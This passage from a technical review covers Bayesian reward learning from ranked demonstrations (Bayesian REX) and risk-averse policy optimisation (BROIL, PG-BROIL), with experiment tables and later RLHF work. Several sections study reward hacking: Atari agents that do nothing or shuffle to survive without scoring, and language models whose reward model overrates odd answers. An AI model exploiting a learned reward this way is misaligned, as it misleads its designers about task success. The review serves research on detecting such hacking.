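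The sampler is a random walk like PolicyWalk's. Each step adds a little Gaussian noise to w and then rescales w to length 1. Without the rescaling, the walk would drift towards larger weights, because doubling w raises the probability of every correctly ordered pair, for example from 0.73 to 0.88 when the returns differ by 1. The prior excludes any w that gives the lowest-ranked game a negative return. For the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps with β at 1, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth of the rest.

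Stored features also allow a policy to be evaluated with little computation. The program plays 100 games with the policy and averages their feature totals to get Φ_π. It then multiplies Φ_π by a matrix W whose rows are the sampled w, and the product WΦ_π gives the policy's expected return under each sampled reward. For example, with two features, Φ_π = (30, 10) and sampled weights of (0.8, 0.6), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.6, −0.8), the returns are 30, 31.6 and 10.

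Brown and colleagues report the mean of this list and its 5th percentile (the VaR at level 0.95), which they treat as a lower bound that the true return should exceed with 95 per cent probability. Because the program averages over the 100 games first, the spread in the list reflects only epistemic risk.

### Mean and MAP rewards on five games

Brown and colleagues trained PPO agents on the mean reward and the MAP reward for 50 million frames each, using the same twelve demonstrations per game as in the T-REX experiments. The table gives true scores, averaged over 30 games.

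| Game | Best demonstration | Mean reward | MAP reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Agents trained on the MAP and mean rewards both beat the best demonstration on every game, though the MAP agent did so by only six points on Seaquest. The mean reward is the safer choice. Its agent scored slightly lower than the MAP agent on Beam Rider and Breakout but more than three times as high on Enduro, which fits Ramachandran and Amir's preference for the mean.

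The mean reward also beat T-REX on three games, but this does not show that Bayesian inference finds better rewards, because Brown and colleagues also removed T-REX's sigmoid function, a change that improved Bayesian REX's results. On Breakout, the agents scored about 390 to 410 even with features learned from the ranking loss alone, so the extra training tasks do not explain the gain over T-REX on that game.

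### Where Bayesian IRL still wins

Bayesian IRL is fast enough in small grid worlds to compare directly with Bayesian REX. Brown and colleagues used 100 random 6-by-6 grids with four features, and measured how far the policy trained on each method's mean reward fell short of the optimal return. The poor demonstrations were random walks, which the experimenters ranked by true reward for Bayesian REX. For the optimal demonstrations, they generated random walks and ranked them below the demonstrations so that Bayesian REX had comparisons to learn from.

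| Method and demonstrations | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, optimal | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Bayesian IRL, poor | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, poor but ranked | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

With optimal demonstrations, Bayesian IRL outperformed Bayesian REX at every number of demonstrations tested, and its lead grew because Bayesian REX stopped improving after about twenty. With poor demonstrations, Bayesian REX did much better than Bayesian IRL. Twenty ranked random walks were about as useful to Bayesian REX as twenty optimal demonstrations were to Bayesian IRL. Two ranked random walks were nearly useless because they give only one comparison.

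Bayesian IRL did so much worse in large part because it assumed a β of 50, which treats a random walker as a near-perfect demonstrator. A version that accepts labels of "good" and "bad" did better, but its lowest loss with twenty demonstrations was still 0.84. The rankings in this test also contained no mistakes.

### Doing nothing in Beam Rider

In Beam Rider, the player shoots at approaching enemy ships. Brown and colleagues tested the lower bounds on four PPO agents, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the true score. They noticed that the better agents also survived longer, so a reward for survival alone could explain much of the ranking. Bayesian REX's sampler could learn such a reward because it compares whole games rather than clips of equal length.

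They therefore added a policy that does nothing. After the player loses a life, the game sends no more enemies until the player moves, so this policy survives until the software ends the game at 99,994 steps.

| Policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
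| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

Doing nothing is the best policy by the mean but by far the worst by the 5th percentile. An agent trained on the mean reward might learn to do nothing, a form of reward hacking that the 5th-percentile bound would reveal.

Dividing the two figures by the number of steps shows where they come from. Doing nothing earns an average of 0.001 per step, compared with 0.012 for agent A. Its total is six times A's only because its games last 73 times as long. The 5th percentile is 0.017 per step below the mean for doing nothing and 0.007 below it for A. The uncertainty per step is therefore only two and a half times as large for doing nothing, but over a whole game the gap between the mean and the 5th percentile grows to 1,660, compared with 9 for A. The errors do not average out because the screen barely changes, so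 a sampled reward function that gives it a low score will do so at every step.

If the do-nothing game were as long as A's, with its rewards per step unchanged, its mean would be about 1.4 and its 5th percentile about −21, and it would rank last on either measure. In this case, comparing games of equal length would have revealed the problem without any measure of risk.

### A good Breakout policy with the worst bound

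The same test on Breakout gave a very different result. Here Brown and colleagues also evaluated the agent trained on the MAP reward, and its true score was 401. The do-nothing policy never releases the ball. The last two columns show the predictions after they added one game by the MAP agent, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one do-nothing game, ranked below them.

| Policy | True score | Mean | 5th percentile | Mean, after two more games | 5th percentile, after two more games |
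|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| MAP agent | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Do nothing | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

At first, the bound ranked the best policy last and ranked doing nothing above agent A. Someone using the bound to decide which agents to trust would have rejected the one that scored 401. Brown and colleagues point out that the best demonstration scored only 32, so no demonstrator had reached the top rows of bricks. The ranked demonstrations were therefore consistent with a reward for hitting only the lower rows, and the MAP agent might do badly under such a reward.

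Game length does not explain the result, since the MAP agent's games lasted 8,780 steps and the do-nothing games 7,000. The gap between the mean and the 5th percentile was about nine times as large per step for the MAP agent, probably because the do-nothing screen, with a full wall and no ball, looks much like the opening of every demonstration.

The standard deviation of a policy's predicted return is √(Φ_πᵀ C Φ_π), where C is the covariance matrix of the sampled weights. Playing in the same way for twice as long doubles Φ_π and so doubles the standard deviation. The standard deviation is also large if the policy's features differ from those of the ranked games in ways that the rankings provide little information about. Neither effect depends on whether the policy plays well. A low bound is therefore a sign of unfamiliar behaviour, which may be a reward hack or better play than anyone demonstrated.

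Two more ranked games corrected both errors in Breakout, but someone had to know which of the two was good. The bound is useful for choosing which games to show that person.

### When the bound misses a hack

On Seaquest, the do-nothing policy had a true score of 0 but a mean predicted return of 2,472 and a 5th percentile of 843. The best of the four PPO agents had a mean predicted return of 56 and a 5th percentile of 25. Nearly all the sampled rewards gave a small positive reward for each step of doing nothing, so the long game raised the do-nothing policy's 5th percentile. Adding one 3,000-step demonstration of doing nothing, ranked last, lowered it to −578.

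Both the bound and the mean ranked the do-nothing policy last on Enduro and Space Invaders. Beam Rider is therefore the only one of the five games in which the bound identified a do-nothing policy as poor when the mean did not.

One more test on Beam Rider used a real reward hack. An agent trained on an early version of Bayesian REX had learned to shuffle left and right between two of the enemies' firing lanes, which kept it alive without scoring. Brown and colleagues compared it with two other agents over the first 2,000 steps:

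| Agent | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true score | 36.7 | 19.5 | 2,135 |
| Trained on the MAP reward | 68.1 | 38.1 | 649 |
| Reward hack | 28.8 | 10.2 | 2 |

Both measures ranked the hack last, but they also ranked the MAP agent above an agent that scored more than three times as much. PPO had trained the MAP agent on a reward from this posterior, so it is not surprising that similar rewards in the posterior also favour it, and a bound computed from the posterior is not an independent check on that agent.

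### Games played badly on purpose

One of the researchers also recorded games in several styles, some meant to fool the learned reward. In an "adversarial" Beam Rider game, the player moved and shot while trying not to hit anything, and in a "pessimal" one, the player sought out enemy fire. Every Beam Rider game lasted 1,000 steps and every Enduro game lasted 3,325.

| Game and style | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
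|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, good | 12.4 | 5.8 | 1,092 |
| Beam Rider, bad | 10.7 | 4.5 | 396 |
| Beam Rider, adversarial | 8.4 | 2.4 | 176 |
| Beam Rider, pessimal | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Enduro, good | 246.7 | −113.2 | 177 |
| Enduro, passing cars and being passed | 230.0 | −130.4 | 44 |
| Enduro, staying behind the last car | 190.8 | −160.6 | 0 |
| Enduro, ramming cars | 148.4 | −214.3 | 0 |

Both measures ranked the styles correctly. On Beam Rider, this is good evidence that the learned reward depends on hitting enemies and not just on moving and shooting. But each style has only one recorded game.

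The absolute values are less reassuring. If the Enduro figures come from the same posterior as the earlier tests, the bound for the good human game (−113) is lower than the bound for the do-nothing policy (−32). This may be because the posterior came from demonstrations by PPO agents, which drove differently from the human.

Space Invaders also shows the effect of game length. Hiding behind a shelter without shooting scored 0 but lasted 938 steps, and had a 5th percentile of 39.0. Shooting only the aliens in two columns scored 315 in 728 steps, and had a 5th percentile of 25.9. When Brown and colleagues counted only the first 600 steps of each game, the three styles that tried to hit aliens ranked highest.

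### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a simpler way to estimate uncertainty. Brown and colleagues trained five T-REX networks from different random starting points and measured uncertainty by how much their predictions differed. They also tried Monte Carlo dropout. For this, they trained one network while randomly switching off some of its last-layer weights, then made 50 predictions with different weights switched off each time.

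The next table gives the 5th percentile of the do-nothing policy's predicted return, marked "last" where it was the lowest of all the policies tested. The scales differ between methods, so only the ranks are comparable.

| Game | Bayesian REX | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | −1,557 (last) | −5,644 (last) | −3,386 (last) |
| Breakout | 1.0 | −95,987 (last) | 3,912 |
| Enduro | −32 (last) | −3,876 (last) | 850 |
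| Seaquest | 843 | −28,210 (last) | 10,479 |
| Space Invaders | 3.8 (last) | −312 | −8.6 (last) |

Dropout did worst. On Breakout and Seaquest, it gave the highest bound of any policy to one that did nothing. Brown and colleagues cite Ian Osband's objection that the spread of dropout's predictions does not shrink as data accumulate, so it may not measure epistemic risk.

The ensemble detected the do-nothing policy more often than Bayesian REX did, partly because on Breakout and Seaquest it predicted lower returns for long games in general, including well-played ones. It rated the weakest Seaquest agent above the three better ones, and the Breakout agent with a true score of 1.8 above the one with 42.7. On Beam Rider, its average predictions ranked agents A to D correctly, but its bounds ranked the best of the four last.

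Agents trained on rewards from the two alternatives, dropout and an ensemble, were also less reliable. Both scored 0 on Seaquest, where the agent trained on Bayesian REX's mean reward scored 735. The dropout agent scored highest on Beam Rider, with 7,243 points, but scored only 53 on Breakout. The ensemble agent scored slightly higher than the mean-reward agent on Beam Rider and Space Invaders, and much lower on Breakout and Enduro.

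Brown and colleagues state that their bounds hold only if the features are good, the sampler has explored the posterior properly and the preferences are accurate. They leave detecting when a relevant feature is missing to future work.

### Cautious rewards since 2025

Newer experiments confirm that methods other than Bayesian REX can make the Breakout error. In their grid-world tests of QVIRL, Bajgar and colleagues evaluated the truly optimal policy under the ValueWalk reference posterior. Its average return over the worst tenth of samples was −4.1, on a scale where random play scores 0 and optimal play 100 under the true reward. The policy optimal for the mean reward scored 59.9 on the same measure. The demonstrations had covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the truly optimal policy did not avoid the rest. Even an accurate posterior will therefore give a good policy a low bound if the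 data do not show that the policy is good.

More evidence fixed the problem in Breakout, and later work chooses that evidence systematically. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) select the starting state for each new demonstration to learn as much as possible about where the current policy may be making mistakes. They aim for a policy whose return is within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ under the posterior. It is enough that each action the policy chooses reduces the return by less than ε(1 − γ) compared with the best action. This threshold is 0.1 if ε is 1 and γ is 0.9. They prove an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed, the first such result for active IRL with noisy demonstrators. However, the method requires a known β, and the work covers only finite sets of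 states and actions.

Researchers now also apply the design of Bayesian REX to language models, where a reward model scores answers to a prompt. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared a Bayesian last layer on frozen features with dropout and two kinds of ensemble. The Bayesian layer uses a Gaussian approximation to the posterior instead of sampling. It had the best combination of accuracy and justified confidence in most settings, but an ensemble beat it on one of the three training datasets. The Bayesian layer worked well only when the frozen features came from a model already trained to judge answers. With features from a general-purpose model, methods that retrained more of the network did better. This matches the Atari result that features learned without the ranking were often useless. The study did not train policies on the rewards.

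*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) makes the related point that a cautious reward is only as informative as the posterior behind it. It adds that Bradley–Terry training on yes-or-no labels treats a preference held with 51 per cent confidence the same as one held with 99 per cent, which makes the resulting probabilities less reliable. Bayesian REX's rankings have the same limitation.

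*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) directly tests caution against reward hacking. A language model wrote 512 answers to each school mathematics question, and a reward model picked one. The chosen answer was correct 71.5 per cent of the time, down from a peak of 79.3 per cent with fewer candidates, because a larger pool contains more odd answers that the reward model overrates. Yu and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward for unfamiliar answers, based on the prediction error of a second network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Accuracy with 512 candidates rose to 81.1 per cent.

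The penalty alone reached 80.3 per cent. On a harder set of reasoning problems, it reached 22.1 per cent, compared with 11.0 per cent when combined with the reward model and 1.7 per cent for the reward model alone. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing typical answers, which works when the model's typical answers are often right. In Breakout, where typical play in the demonstrations scored about 14 points, the same preference would rule out the agent that scored 401. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for similarly rejecting answers that are better but slightly unfamiliar.

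## Trading return against risk when the reward is uncertain (BROIL)

With Bayesian REX, PPO trains a policy on one reward, such as the posterior mean, and the risk calculation comes afterwards. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, put the risk into the training objective. Their method, BROIL, takes sampled rewards from any posterior and finds the policy that maximises

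λ × (expected return) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of the return),

where both terms are computed over the sampled rewards. At λ = 1, this is the best policy for the mean reward. At λ = 0, only the worst 1 − α share of rewards matters.

The right balance between return and risk depends on the task. Brown and colleagues compare a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road with a robot vacuum that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should treat the object as a hazard, while the robot can carry on with little risk. Too much caution can also be a problem, as when a car never merges onto a busy motorway.

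### A shortcut and a detour

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut or a detour. The shortcut returns 10 under rewards with a total probability of 0.9 and −20 under the rest. The detour returns 6 under every reward. The shortcut has the higher mean, at 7, but its CVaR at α = 0.9 is −20. Its BROIL score is

7λ − 20(1 − λ) = 27λ − 20,

and the detour's score is always 6. The shortcut therefore wins only when λ exceeds 26/27, or about 0.963.

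Even a λ of 0.9, which puts most of the weight on expected return, rules out the path with the higher expected return in this example. This is because BROIL's score is equivalent to an expected return with altered probabilities. It multiplies the probability of each reward in the policy's worst 1 − α share by λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α), and the probability of every other reward by λ. The bad case, whose actual probability is 0.1, therefore counts as if its probability were 0.19 at λ = 0.9 and 0.55 at λ = 0.5.

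The effect of λ also depends on α. At λ = 0.5, BROIL weights the worst rewards at 5.5 times their probability if α is 0.9, and at 50.5 times if α is 0.99.

### Turning the objective into a linear program

Searching over policies directly is awkward because the return is a complicated function of the action probabilities. BROIL searches over state-action frequencies instead. The frequency u(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The return under a sampled reward R_i is then a weighted sum,

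R_i·u = Σ R_i(s, a) u(s, a).

The frequencies must be ones that some policy could produce. For every state s, this requires

Σ_a u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′),

with no negative frequencies. The left side counts visits to s. The right side adds the probability of starting there to the discounted arrivals from all states. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that any u satisfying these constraints comes from a policy that chooses a in s with probability u(s, a)/Σ_b u(s, b).

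CVaR is harder to fit into a linear program because its formula contains a maximum over the cutoff σ and a max(0, ·) for each shortfall below it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, solved both problems for investment portfolios. They showed that a solver can choose the cutoff and the portfolio together, and that an extra variable can stand in for each shortfall. In BROIL, frequencies replace the holdings in a portfolio, and sampled rewards replace the sampled market returns. If p_i is the probability of reward R_i, the program is to maximise

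λ Σ p_i (R_i·u) + (1 − λ) (σ − Σ p_i z_i / (1 − α))

over u, σ and z, subject to the constraints on u and

z_i ≥ σ − R_i·u and z_i ≥ 0.

A larger z_i lowers the objective, so at λ below 1 the solver reduces each z_i to the actual shortfall, or to zero if there is none. (The paper's appendix prints a plus sign before the sum of shortfalls, which would let the objective grow without limit. The minus sign follows from the formula in its main text.)

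Standard software solves this program quickly, taking about two minutes on a laptop for a grid with 3,600 states. Brown and colleagues cite an earlier method that took two hours on a grid of similar size, but it optimised CVaR with a known reward, where the risk comes from chance in the environment. That problem involves the whole distribution of outcomes under one reward, whereas BROIL uses only the average return under each sampled reward.

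The two minutes do not include sampling the posterior, which is usually the slow part. The program also needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, so it cannot handle Atari screens. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the objective to continuous states and actions.

### Why cautious policies randomise

Suppose two rewards are equally probable. Action A is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, and action B is the reverse. A policy that chooses A with probability p has expected returns of 10p and 10(1 − p). At α = 0.5, CVaR is the smaller of the two. Always choosing the same action gives a CVaR of 0, but choosing each action half the time gives an expected return of 5 under either reward, which is the best possible result at λ = 0.

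The guarantee applies to the average over the policy's random choices. From the learner's point of view, a single choice under the mixed policy still earns either 10 or 0 with equal probability, just as it would under a policy that always chooses A. Mixing helps when the total reward over many choices matters.

The same example shows why BROIL does not optimise VaR. At α = 0.5, VaR is the larger of the two returns, so it is 10 at p = 0, falls to 5 at the even mix and rises to 10 again at p = 1. A solver that improves the policy in small steps will end at whichever extreme is closer to its starting point. Here both extremes are equally good, but in larger problems some peaks may be much lower than others. CVaR has no peaks lower than its maximum. It also accounts for the shortcut's return of −20, which VaR at α = 0.9 ignores.

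Exact methods for optimising VaR do not scale well. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, found that some forms of percentile optimisation can be solved efficiently but others are highly intractable. Steimle et al. (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, note that earlier exact methods for finding one policy for several candidate models of a task relied on integer programming and worked only on small tasks.

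### Replacing machine parts

The first BROIL experiment models a factory with many machines, where mixing actions is practical. A machine passes through four states as it ages, and in each state the factory can replace parts or do nothing. The cost of replacing parts is normally distributed. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but that cost follows a gamma distribution whose tail lengthens as the machine ages. There are no demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from these priors and set α to 0.99.

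At λ = 1, the policy never replaces anything, because doing nothing is cheaper on average. As λ falls, it replaces parts some of the time. At λ = 0, it always replaces them in the oldest state and does so with some probability in the second and third.

Plotting each policy's expected return against its CVaR gives the efficient frontier, the set of policies for which neither figure can improve without the other getting worse. In this experiment, a small sacrifice in expected return greatly improved CVaR. Long tails in the prior make such a trade-off likely. With 2,000 samples and α at 0.99, CVaR is an average over only 20 rewards, so the policy may be partly fitted to those samples.

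Risk aversion helped much less in the grid-world tests of QVIRL. Bajgar and colleagues compared the policy for the mean reward with one that optimised only CVaR at α = 0.9 (λ = 0). They evaluated both under the ValueWalk reference posterior, on a scale where 100 is the optimal return under the true reward.

| Posterior used for planning | Policy | Expected return | Average over worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
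| ValueWalk | Mean reward | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | CVaR | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Mean reward | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 89.6 | 49.7 |

With the reference posterior, caution lowered expected return by 4.4 points and raised return in the worst tenth by 2.2, a gain smaller than the standard error of either worst-tenth figure. With QVIRL's approximate posterior, it lowered expected return by 16.8 points and raised return in the worst tenth by 0.7. A user who plots the frontier before choosing λ can at least see whether the trade is worthwhile according to the posterior.

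### Absolute return or return relative to the demonstrator

BROIL can apply its risk measure either to the policy's return under each sampled reward or to that return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward. Brown and colleagues call this difference baseline regret, although higher values are better. In the linear program, the difference replaces R_i·u. If the reward is linear in features, the demonstrator's return is computed from the average feature counts of the demonstrations.

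At λ = 1, both versions give the same policy because the demonstrator's average return is constant. At lower λ, they can give opposite policies. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut over one white square and one red square, or a detour over four white squares. The demonstrator crossed four white squares. Two candidate rewards are equally probable, and α is 0.5.

| Reward per square | Shortcut | Detour | Shortcut minus demonstrator | Detour minus demonstrator |
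|---|---|---|---|---|
| White −3, red −4 | −7 | −12 | +5 | 0 |
| White −1, red −5 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

If the robot is cautious about absolute return, it takes the shortcut at every λ, because the worst outcome is −12, from a long walk over heavily penalized white squares. If it is cautious about its lead over the demonstrator, the white-square penalty no longer matters, because the demonstrator incurred it too. The only possible loss is then the −2 from crossing red, so the robot takes the detour until λ exceeds 4/7.

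Brown and colleagues found the same reversal in a grid of red and white squares with an exit in one corner. The single demonstration stayed on white all the way to the exit but did not cover the top right, where the shortest way out crosses red. They sampled 2,000 reward functions with Bayesian IRL and set α to 0.95. At λ = 0, the policy based on absolute return took the shortcut through red, while the one based on baseline regret avoided red completely. As λ rose, the baseline-regret policy crossed red more readily.

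Rescaling each pair of weights to length 1 probably contributed to the first result. If both colours are penalised and red is worse, the penalty for red must be between 0.71 and 1, while the penalty for white can be anything from 0 to 0.71. No such reward makes red catastrophic, so the main uncertainty about absolute return comes from white.

A cautious planner needs a reference point because demonstrations provide little information about the absolute level of reward. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to one candidate reward raises every policy's return equally, so it doesn't change which policies that reward favours. But it can move that candidate into or out of the worst 5 per cent of candidates. Subtracting the demonstrator's return from each policy's return cancels the constant.

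Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* when planning for the worst of several sampled rewards. Suppose action A beats action B by 5 under nine rewards and loses by 1 under a tenth. Setting B's return to zero under every reward makes A's worst return −1, so the planner chooses B. Setting A's return to zero instead makes B's worst return −5, so the planner chooses A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the starting state, the average feature counts from training, and a measure of the total reward available. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps.

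A demonstrator is a sensible baseline for measuring regret if the demonstrator is competent. Copying the demonstrator gives zero regret relative to this baseline under every reward, so a fully cautious policy may copy even a poor demonstrator. With demonstrations from several people, the baseline is their average, so a few bad demonstrators lower the standard for a safe policy. BROIL does not model skill itself, so it relies on the method that supplied the posterior to account for bad demonstrations.

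### Planning for the worst possible reward

Syed and colleagues had already used state-action frequencies for imitation, in a method called LPAL. It has no posterior. It assumes that the reward is a weighted average of known features, with weights that are nonnegative and add up to 1, and finds

max over π of min over j of (Φ_j(π) − Φ_j(demonstrator)),

where Φ_j is the count of feature j. The worst weighting puts everything on the feature where the policy has the smallest lead, so no other weighting needs checking. Copying the demonstrator gives a lead of zero in every feature. The best policy must do at least as well, so it matches or beats the demonstrator under every allowed reward, apart from errors in estimating the counts. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, had earlier shown that an algorithm based on a similar idea can do substantially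 better than the expert.

Nonnegative weights help because they specify which features are good. In a driving simulator, three experts were each ideal in one respect (speed, avoiding collisions or staying on the road) and mediocre in the others. With randomly chosen weights, the experts scored 8.25, 6.32 and 7.49, and LPAL scored 8.84, 7.26 and 8.12. The older algorithm scored higher, at 9.83, 8.76 and 9.74. Syed and colleagues suggest that LPAL fails to choose well among the many policies that beat a poor expert. In BROIL, any λ above zero breaks ties in CVaR in favor of higher expected return.

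Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with a version of LPAL that has no information about which features are good. In this version, the worst-case reward penalises the largest difference from the demonstrator's feature counts in either direction, so the policy can do no better than match them. This version lacks the advantage LPAL had in the driving test. The change is still reasonable, because Syed and colleagues recommend adding the negative of every feature when the signs are unknown, which has the same effect.

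On the red-and-white grid, LPAL avoided red but moved very randomly to match the demonstrator's feature counts, and it did not always leave quickly. Maximum-entropy IRL also matches feature counts but keeps the policy as random as possible. It sometimes crossed red and sometimes moved away from the exit. With baseline regret as the measure, BROIL achieved a higher expected value and a higher CVaR than either method.

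The comparison favours BROIL by design. The researchers did not choose a true reward for the grid. They evaluated every policy under the same posterior that BROIL used to optimise its policies, so no policy can lie above BROIL's frontier on that measure. The experiment shows that the other two policies were far from the frontier, but it cannot show which policy would earn the most under a real demonstrator's reward.

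### When the posterior leaves out the true reward

CVaR protects only against rewards that the posterior contains. If no sampled reward penalizes lava, BROIL's policy will cross it even at λ = 0. Brown and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety.

In experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer wrote a reward for a robot after considering only maps without lava. Their method treated that reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, so the value of lava remained uncertain, and worst-case planning usually kept the robot away from it. They warn that the method fails if the prior gives no weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if the robot sees terrain only as colour values, there may be no weighted sum of those values that describes what the designer wants. They also point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar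 will miss good things too, such as a pot of gold.

A posterior that is too narrow causes a similar failure. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tested agents that planned routes from fixed records. When the records contained only a few observations of a hazard, an agent that optimised CVaR using a single estimate of the danger drove into the hazard, while an agent that applied the same rule to a set of plausible estimates avoided it. In the grid worlds of Bajgar and colleagues, AVRIL's posterior was overconfident, and a policy that optimised CVaR under it averaged only 14.0 over the worst tenth of the reference posterior, compared with 62.1 for the cautious policy based on the reference itself.

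Language-model researchers often use several reward models in place of a posterior. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that these ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* notes that the models can share failures, in which case neither their average nor their minimum reveals the error.

### Choosing λ

Brown and colleagues let users set BROIL's λ and α according to their tolerance for risk, but few people could state that tolerance as a weight between a mean and a CVaR. Expressing the choice as altered probabilities makes it more concrete. For example, a user who wants the worst 5 per cent of rewards to count double would set α to 0.95 and λ to 18/19 (about 0.95). At λ = 0.5, those rewards would count 10.5 times as much as their probability warrants.

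The same difficulty arises in later work on language models. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) weights ordinary performance by λ and worst-case performance by 1 − λ, and chooses λ by experiment. This requires an independent way to judge the resulting policies, which a learner with only demonstrations may not have.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* proposes using a number that developers already set, the strength b of the penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. The cautious reward is

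−b log E[exp(−r/b)],

where the average is over the uncertain reward r. It approaches the mean of r as b grows and the lowest possible r as b shrinks. If r has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2b). This removes a setting, but the paper acknowledges that the two kinds of caution are distinct and need not share a coefficient. BROIL could use this measure of risk in place of CVaR, although its linear program would become a more general convex problem.

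Worst-case methods have no λ, but the user still has to decide which rewards to guard against. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from an imperfect reward and a reference policy. They consider every reward whose correlation with the imperfect one is r on the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and maximise the return under the worst of them. As in LPAL, the guarantee is relative. It is a lower bound on the improvement over the reference policy, and it holds only if the true reward is in the assumed set. A lower r makes the policy more cautious, and the user has to choose r without seeing the true reward.

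## Risk-averse policies in continuous control and Atari Boxing (PG-BROIL)

BROIL's linear program cannot handle the continuous states of a robot arm, so Brown and colleagues suggested optimising the same objective with policy gradients, the family of methods that includes PPO. A year later, Zaynah Javed, Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced such a method, PG-BROIL, in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. It can sample rewards from a prior or from a Bayesian REX posterior.

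### Scoring one batch of play under every reward

Each update has five steps:

1. The program runs the current policy and records a batch of trajectories.
2. It scores the same batch under every sampled reward. The average score under reward r_i is v_i, an estimate of the policy's expected return if r_i is the true reward.
3. It finds the cutoff σ that marks the start of the worst cases. As a function of σ, the CVaR formula consists of straight lines that meet at the values v_i, so the program only has to try each v_i and keep the one that gives the highest result.
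4. It gives each reward the weight p_i × (λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α)) if v_i is at or below the cutoff, and p_i × λ otherwise, where p_i is the reward's probability.
5. For each recorded action, it estimates the advantage under every reward, meaning how much better the action was than the policy's average choice in that state. It adds up these advantages using the weights, and PPO makes actions with a positive total more likely.

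Suppose five equally probable rewards give the policy returns of −10, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and α is 0.7. Using each return as the cutoff gives −10, −6, −6.7, −8.7 and −12, respectively. The highest is −6, so the cutoff is 2 and the CVaR is −6. At λ = 0.5, the two rewards with returns at or below the cutoff each get a weight of 0.43, and the other three each get 0.1.

Scoring a batch under many rewards takes extra computation but no extra runs of the policy, and on a real robot those runs are usually the slow part.

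Because advantages are linear in the reward, each update amounts to an ordinary PPO step on one blended reward. At λ = 1 the blend is the mean reward, which stays fixed throughout training. At λ = 0 it contains only the rewards under which the current policy does worst. As the policy improves under those rewards, it may come to do worst under others, so the blend can change between updates.

The weight formula gives the tail too much weight when there are few reward functions. In the example, the worst 30 per cent of cases includes only half the probability of the reward function at the cutoff, but the formula counts all of it, so the weights at λ = 0 add up to 1.33 instead of 1.

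Javed and colleagues also derive a version of PG-BROIL for baseline regret, which is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's return does not depend on the policy, so it affects only which reward functions fall in the tail.

### A shortcut over grey ground

The first experiments used priors that the researchers wrote by hand, with no demonstrations. In one, a simulated point mass has to reach a goal, and the direct route crosses grey ground. Grey ground might be long grass, which is usually easy to cross but can hide a hole. Each step on it earns an unknown bonus:

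| Bonus per grey step | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The average bonus is +5. (The paper's printed formula subtracts the bonus, which would turn −500 into a large gain, but its text treats −500 as the danger.)

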